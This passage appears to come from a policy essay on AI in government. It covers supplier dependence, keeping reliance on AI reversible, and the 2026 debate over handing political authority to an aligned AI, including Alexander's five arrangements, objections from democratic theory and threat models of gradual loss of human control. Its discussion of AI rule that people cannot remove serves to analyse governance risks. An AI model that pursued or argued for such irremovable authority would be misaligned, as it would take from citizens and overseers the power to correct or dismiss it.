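The average number of failures is the same whether agencies share one AI system or use separate ones. With separate systems, though, agencies whose systems still work can lend staff to one whose system has failed. A shared system is easier to inspect and repair, so it may be the better choice for translating leaflets, even if it may be a bad choice for deciding who goes to prison.

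Governments that buy AI from several companies may still find that the systems make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. If one agency's AI wrongly refuses a citizen, the next agency's AI may therefore do the same.

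### Depending on the supplier

A government that rents its AI also depends on the company that makes it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

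A federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

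The Pentagon has a point, because a general should not find out during a war that a company has changed what the army's software will do. But a supplier's refusal can also protect citizens. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order to spy on the public, the company that trains it may be one of the few left who can object. It would be better for a legislature to set limits on how the government uses AI than to leave them to a contract between a chief executive and a defence secretary.

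Foreign customers are more exposed because another government can cut off their access, as the United States did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. A European health ministry that relied on either model would have had no formal say in the decision. Albania has a similar weakness because its agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

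### Keeping dependence reversible

Sienicki and Sienicki consider people permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A government can therefore depend on AI a good deal without permanently disempowering people, as long as it keeps ways to reverse that dependence.

One safeguard is to keep people who can still do the work without AI. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly in case an enemy disabled satellite navigation. A benefits agency that had replaced 1,000 caseworkers with AI could keep 50 to decide a random sample of claims without it, and compare their decisions with the AI's. If the AI failed, and each caseworker could train four more in three months, the agency would have 250 after three months and 1,250 after six. Meanwhile, the experienced staff could handle the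 most urgent claims. If nobody had kept the skill, the agency would first have to find someone who could teach it.

Rival suppliers help if an agency can switch between them. To switch, it would need to own its records, keep them in a format that other systems can read, and test a second model on real cases before having to rely on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. A government could also run a model on its own computers so that no company could withdraw it, but it would then have to maintain the model itself.

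Agencies also need to rehearse working without AI. When criminals attacked the Irish health service's computers in May 2021, staff went back to pen and paper, and the service took about four months to restore its systems. A planned rehearsal lets an agency find out before a real outage whether staff have the phone numbers they need and the authority to approve payments.

Finally, a legislature can make an AI's powers expire. Each grant of authority might end after two years unless legislators chose to renew it, which they could do only if the agency had recently worked without the system for a week and published the results. Legislators would then have current evidence of how stopping would affect the agency's work.

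These measures become harder to use as AI becomes more capable, because some of its work will be beyond any human. If an AI defends a power grid against attacks that change every second, no team of retired engineers can replace it, and the only realistic fallback is another AI. A country that turned off its automated defences for a week would show its rivals when to attack. It could turn them off in one region at a time, or agree with its rivals to hold tests together. If neither is possible, legislators will not know whether they could still take back the AI's authority, which is a good reason to grant it only for a short time, or not at all.

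## Should people hand political authority to an aligned AI?

In the autumn of 2026, writers and AI executives argued over whether people should let an AI rule if they could examine its aims and found them good, and if it governed better than any human. Most reasons for limiting an AI's authority would not apply to such an AI, because it would not scheme, favour its maker or send people false bills.

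### Government as a service

The best-known defence of handover is Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates two views his critics tend to conflate. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even if this overrides human interests, a view almost everyone in AI safety opposes. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this second view plausible.

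Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes one successionist, the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer before the main one takes over. If an AI government let people starve to make room for data centres, Davis might think humanity had fulfilled its purpose, while Alexander would consider it a disaster.

Alexander treats the state as a provider of services, which people may automate as they automate others. Nobody loses her freedom when a lift no longer needs an operator. Voters also let experts make some decisions. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, partly because ministers are tempted to cut them before elections, and few Britons felt less free. If an AI could improve health care and policing in the same way, insisting on human ministers would leave both services worse than they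 could be, and some patients would die as a result.

The Bank of England is a limited precedent because Parliament can take back the Bank's power. Governments also decide which services to provide and who pays for them, as well as delivering them. In Fukuyama's example of the city without clean water, an AI might lay the pipes cheaply, but residents would still disagree about whether the rich should pay more. A supporter of handover can answer that an aligned AI would find a fairer division than the residents would reach by haggling, though this assumes that some divisions are fair regardless of who chooses them.

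### Five ways to put AI in charge

Alexander's essay presents five arrangements. The names of the first four suggest familiar political models, and the table describes a natural version of each.

| Arrangement | What the AI would do | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Step in if a government breaks the constitution | Elections and everyday policy |
| President Claude | Run the ministries and command the armed forces | Laws, budgets and perhaps the AI's dismissal |
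| Parliament of Angels | Debate and pass laws on behalf of different groups | Perhaps which AI represents them |
| Night Watchman | Prevent violence, theft and fraud | Nearly everything else |
| God | Arrange the world as it thinks best | Whatever the AI leaves to them |

The name **Kemalist AI** refers to Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. It overthrew governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced others out in 1971 and 1997. After the first coup, the new rulers hanged the prime minister, Adnan Menderes. An aligned AI would presumably be gentler, but somebody would still have to decide when a government had broken the constitution. If the AI made the final decision, it could veto any law, even if it rarely did. Plan A includes a narrow version of this arrangement, in which an AI refuses to launch missiles for someone attempting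 a coup.

A legislature with the power to dismiss an AI president could replace it fairly easily, but only if the AI chose to step down, because the president commands the army. An aligned AI would step down, but legislators would be relying on its character, whereas today they can rely on officers refusing to fight for a president who has lost office.

AIs aligned with different groups would give people better representatives, but they would not end political conflict. James Madison wrote in 1788 that if angels governed men, the government would need no controls, but angels could still disagree. An AI aligned with landlords and one aligned with tenants would support different rent laws, so they would need a voting rule, and somebody would have to decide how many seats each group got.

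**Night Watchman.** In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people against violence, theft and fraud and does little else. Robert Nozick defended this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). To reliably stop wars and engineered pandemics, an AI would have to be able to defeat every army and watch every laboratory, even though this role sounds like the most modest of the five. People would have great freedom in daily life but almost no chance of removing the AI.

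**God.** Teslo thinks Alexander seems to favour this last arrangement. Once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would be willing to tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If people value governing themselves, an aligned AI would count that among their interests and might hand most decisions back. People would then govern themselves with the AI's permission, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be good enough.

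### Is democracy valuable only for its results?

Some philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, think people should have whichever form of government produces the best results over time. On this view, democracy is justified because rulers whom nobody can remove usually abuse their power, and there would be no reason to keep elections if an aligned AI produced better results.

John Stuart Mill considered a similar proposal in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a good despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything for a passive people, and objected that his subjects would lose the habit of thinking and acting for themselves. This objection is about the results of despotism, so an AI that agreed with Mill could meet it by leaving some decisions to people. It might let towns run their own schools, for example, even if it could easily run them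 itself.

Other philosophers value democracy for its own sake. Thomas Christiano argues that when people disagree about matters that affect them all, an equal vote publicly treats them as equals. Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), argues that democracy prevents some people from being the social inferiors of others. Both arguments count against giving power to an AI's owners, but Kolodny's has less force against giving it to the AI itself. If the AI is not a person, everyone might be equally subject to it, as they are to the weather, without having a human superior.

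Philip Pettit's account of freedom is more of a problem for handover. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. An AI that nobody can remove would be in the master's position. Defenders of handover might reply that a perfectly aligned AI would be incapable of deciding to mistreat people. For that to be true, the AI's aims would have to be good today and stay good for as long as it ruled.

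The Irish philosopher John Danaher brought this debate to software in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he meant a system in which algorithms make or heavily constrain public decisions. He modelled his argument on one that David Estlund had examined about rule by the wise:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how people reached them.
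2. Some decision-makers are better than everyone else at finding those decisions.
3. Those who are better at finding them should have the authority to decide.
4. So the better decision-makers should rule.

Estlund wrote about human decision-makers, and Danaher considered what follows if algorithms make the decisions. Estlund rejects the third step because knowing the right answer does not entitle anyone to impose it. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to control his diet. Authority needs a justification that people with different reasonable outlooks can accept, and Estlund doubts they would agree on who is wise. An AI with a long public record might win wider agreement than any group of graduates, at least about its forecasts, but people would find it harder to agree that it had the right values.

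Danaher was more concerned that people would no longer be able to take part in decisions or understand them. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of government, but they would lose the better decisions that algorithms make. Or they could try to accommodate the algorithms, for instance by requiring human review or using technology to improve their own abilities. He doubted that either course would succeed without sacrificing other things people value. Human review, for example, becomes a formality if the reviewer cannot follow the algorithm's reasoning.

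Anyone who values self-government for its own sake should say how much they would give up for it. Nearly five million children under five die each year. If AI rule would halve that number, ministers could still prevent many of the same deaths by following an AI's advice while keeping the authority to reject it. Keeping human rule would then mean accepting the deaths that occur because ministers reject good advice or act on it too slowly, rather than all of the more than two million a year that AI rule would prevent. That could still be a large number, as the pandemic showed.

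### Who would have to agree?

In her essay, Teslo describes someone at a large AI company who remarked casually that a hopefully benevolent AI would rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to AI rule.

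Her objection applies even if the AI would rule perfectly. A surgeon who is certain an operation will help still needs the patient's consent, and the few thousand people who build the leading AI systems have not asked the other eight billion people for their consent to be ruled by an AI.

People could decide by referendum. But if 60% of the world voted for permanent AI rule in 2040, the other 40% could never reverse the result. With a voting age of 18, nobody under 58 in 2080 would have been old enough to vote. People are also born under constitutions they never chose, but they can usually amend them. A supporter of handover could therefore propose that the AI hold a vote every ten years and give up power if it lost. This would answer most of Teslo's objection, so the need for consent is a reason to keep an AI's authority removable, rather than to refuse it any.

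Teslo also worries that people will no longer be useful to one another once AI does all the work. She may be right, but the same thing could happen if human ministers governed an automated economy.

### Zhou's objection that humanity has no single will

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) questions whether an AI could be aligned with humanity at all. He sees every person as a coalition of wills that compete for control, and every group as a larger coalition. He thinks proposals like Yudkowsky's start from a mistake, because nobody has a single "extrapolated volition" to hand over to a machine. Conflict between these wills is often productive and never ends with everybody winning, so he argues that a permanent peace creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. Zhou concludes that nobody could be trusted with absolute power, and states that he does not consent.

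A strong objection to the arrangement Alexander calls God is that an AI, however wise, can't satisfy everyone when people want incompatible things. Suppose farmers want to shoot wolves and city-dwellers want to protect them. An AI can look for a compromise, such as fences and compensation, but some farmers will want no wolves and some city-dwellers will want no shooting, so it will have to disappoint some of them.

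The objection is weaker against arrangements that rely on wishes nearly everyone shares. Farmers and city-dwellers both want to avoid dying in an engineered pandemic, and a Night Watchman could protect them from one without taking a position on wolves. Human governments also disappoint people often, but the losing side can try again at the next election. Zhou's argument is most convincing as a reason to preserve that chance.

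Zhou also describes a loss of agency that can happen without a change of government. He hears Claude's style in conference talks, videos and emails from people who used to have their own. A friend had Claude optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game he had never run, and held a new world record a couple of days later. These are anecdotes, but they are relevant to democracy because elections may reveal little more than one model's outputs if voters and legislators all take their opinions from it.

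### Ball's objection to inevitability

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. He said people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. "I despise the silent consensus," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

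Believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. An engineer who thinks nothing can keep people in charge has little reason to spend a year designing something that might. According to Mowshowitz, Teslo told *The New York Times* that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

Ball's evidence against inevitability comes from the labour market. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This suggests they overestimated how quickly capable AI displaces people. It is much weaker evidence about where the process ends, since organisations also took decades to adapt to electricity. Ball concedes that he may be wrong, and says that people may have to abandon many of liberalism's basic principles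 if companies run entirely by AI start to beat human competitors.

His argument works better against the resigned employee whom Teslo met than against Alexander, who defends handover as something that could be good for people. Someone can deny that handover is inevitable and still choose an AI president.

### Where the companies stand

On 25 November, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humans should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them, and that executives at rival companies increasingly objected to this idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security.

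凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese account based on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that Amodei wrote that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished giving up human will from letting AI do particular tasks with more autonomy, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish. He also accused his rivals of posturing about human control while selling products that automate work just as much as Anthropic's do.

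Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writings that he supports handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. There is some evidence for this. Parekh notes that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview, and that Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AI "Minds" run a rich civilisation and humans live comfortably under their care, as the closest picture of a good future. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, reports that an old Anthropic slide that came out in litigation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

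Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, thinks the denial is consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He doubts that the 2023 slide went through full corporate approval. He also thinks the Axios wording is uncharitable, because anyone who lets Claude write code has surrendered some decision-making power to it.

None of this shows what Amodei privately believes. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than a week earlier, so he had a commercial reason to disown an unpopular idea, and his rivals had a commercial reason to attribute it to him. The company's conduct will be better evidence. Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic says it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human oversight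 and understanding, and Amodei suggests that AI self-improvement may need limits. If Anthropic kept to such a limit while a rival overtook it, his denial would be much more convincing.

Lovely objects to all the leading companies. He argues that truly democratic control of AI is incompatible with trying to replace people with machines, because nobody voted for that and nobody would. His claim that nobody would vote for it is a prediction. Voters might accept being replaced at work in return for a large enough income, though no company has offered them that choice.

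In *People must remain in control of the future*, published five days after Amodei's post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue that AI should maximise human empowerment. They give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has also said that people should not accept handing society over to AI. The leaders of three large AI companies therefore publicly reject handover, but the companies continue to build systems that could make it possible.

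### How many people want this?

Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside them. These figures are impressions from conversations. Williams cites the same estimate, so his article is not independent confirmation. "Some version" could cover anything from an AI that guards the constitution to one that rules the universe, and someone who welcomes the first might dread the second.

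Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the public, but an older poll suggests that support depends on what people think they are being offered. For *European Tech Insights 2021*, researchers at IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving their seats to an AI. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of Britons were against. In China 75% were in favour, and in the United States 60% were against.

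The 2021 poll came before ChatGPT, and some respondents may have been expressing contempt for politicians more than confidence in software. It also asked about replacing only some legislators, which would leave the others able to reverse the decision. A better poll would ask separately about an AI that voters could dismiss and one they could not. Still, given the result, opponents of handover can't assume that voters will defend human government if it keeps disappointing them.

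### Do opponents have a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz thinks that every alternative to handover he knows of, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or would soon collapse, which he raises as a difficulty for his own side. He thinks most AI companies know that people do not want handover but have nothing better to offer, so they talk about democracy and hope someone will find a solution.

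Humans could lose control through competition. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observes that organisations keep handing more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goals, because those that do have been the most successful. Suppose two countries start out equal. One lets AI make every decision and its economy grows by 30% a year. The other requires human approval for everything and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the first economy is about five times as large as the second. If the growth rates were 3% and 2% instead, it would be only about 22% larger. Keeping humans in charge is therefore much harder in an intelligence explosion than in ordinary times.

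The gap shrinks if people approve only the most important decisions, such as going to war, amending the constitution and renewing the AI's mandate. If this lowers the second country's annual growth by one percentage point instead of ten, to 29%, the first country's economy is about 17% larger after 20 years. A treaty might contain such a small difference. Danaher's worry about comprehension would still apply, because people would need to understand the decisions they kept for themselves, but they would have fewer to study.

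OpenAI proposes setting "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in full in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, and considers them a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI wants to track progress with perplexity, a measure that its chief scientist defends as a common standard for developers in Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

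exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

Next-token prediction is a sensible way to compare two models on the same text, but a poor way to compare a model with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse at this task than a model about as good as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Yet GPT-1 could not have done the work of even a local government. To compare an AI with people, regulators would need a different test, such as whether a team of experts can follow the AI's work and correct its mistakes.

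The word "evolving" could also undo the limit. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, and the rules let AI be 1.5 times as capable as people who use already approved AI. If each new system raised its users to its own level, the limit would rise by half each time, and after ten rounds it would be about 58 times the starting level. If regulators compared AI with unaided people instead, the limit would stay at 1.5 times their ability, but companies would have to give up most of the benefits of superintelligence to obey it.

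**Many AIs instead of one.** Parekh expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, rather than one or two being in charge. This fits Zhou's picture of competing wills and would make it harder for one faulty system to ruin everything. But billions of loyal assistants would pursue their owners' quarrels, so people would still need courts and police able to restrain them. Owners who checked their AI's decisions less often would act faster than their neighbours. Having many AIs could therefore lead to the same loss of control gradually, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

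Mowshowitz himself would prefer that no one build superintelligence. A ban would postpone the question of who should govern a world with superintelligence, but it depends on a treaty that may collapse, and a society that kept the ban for 30 years would still have to decide what to do afterwards.

AI could run much of the government under a mandate that lapses unless voters renew it. Mowshowitz could fairly call this arrangement unstable too, because voters might stop paying attention or come to depend on the AI too much to refuse renewal. But supporters of permanent AI rule still have to explain what permanence adds, which depends partly on how sure people are that the AI is aligned.

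Suppose permanent rule by an aligned AI is worth 100 and permanent rule by a misaligned one is worth 0. If people can remove the AI, rule by an aligned one is worth a little less than 100, because elections interrupt its work. If it turns out to be misaligned, people dismiss it and end up with an outcome worth 50. The table shows how confident people would have to be that the AI is aligned for permanent rule to be the better choice.

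| Value of a removable aligned AI | Confidence needed to prefer permanent rule |
|---|---|
| 80 | 71% |
| 95 | 91% |
| 99 | 98% |

If dismissing a misaligned AI worked only half the time, the last figure would fall to about 96%. Alexander's condition is that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned, which is therefore very demanding if regular elections do little harm. Someone completely certain of the AI's alignment would prefer permanent rule in every row, unless she valued the right to dismiss her rulers for its own sake.
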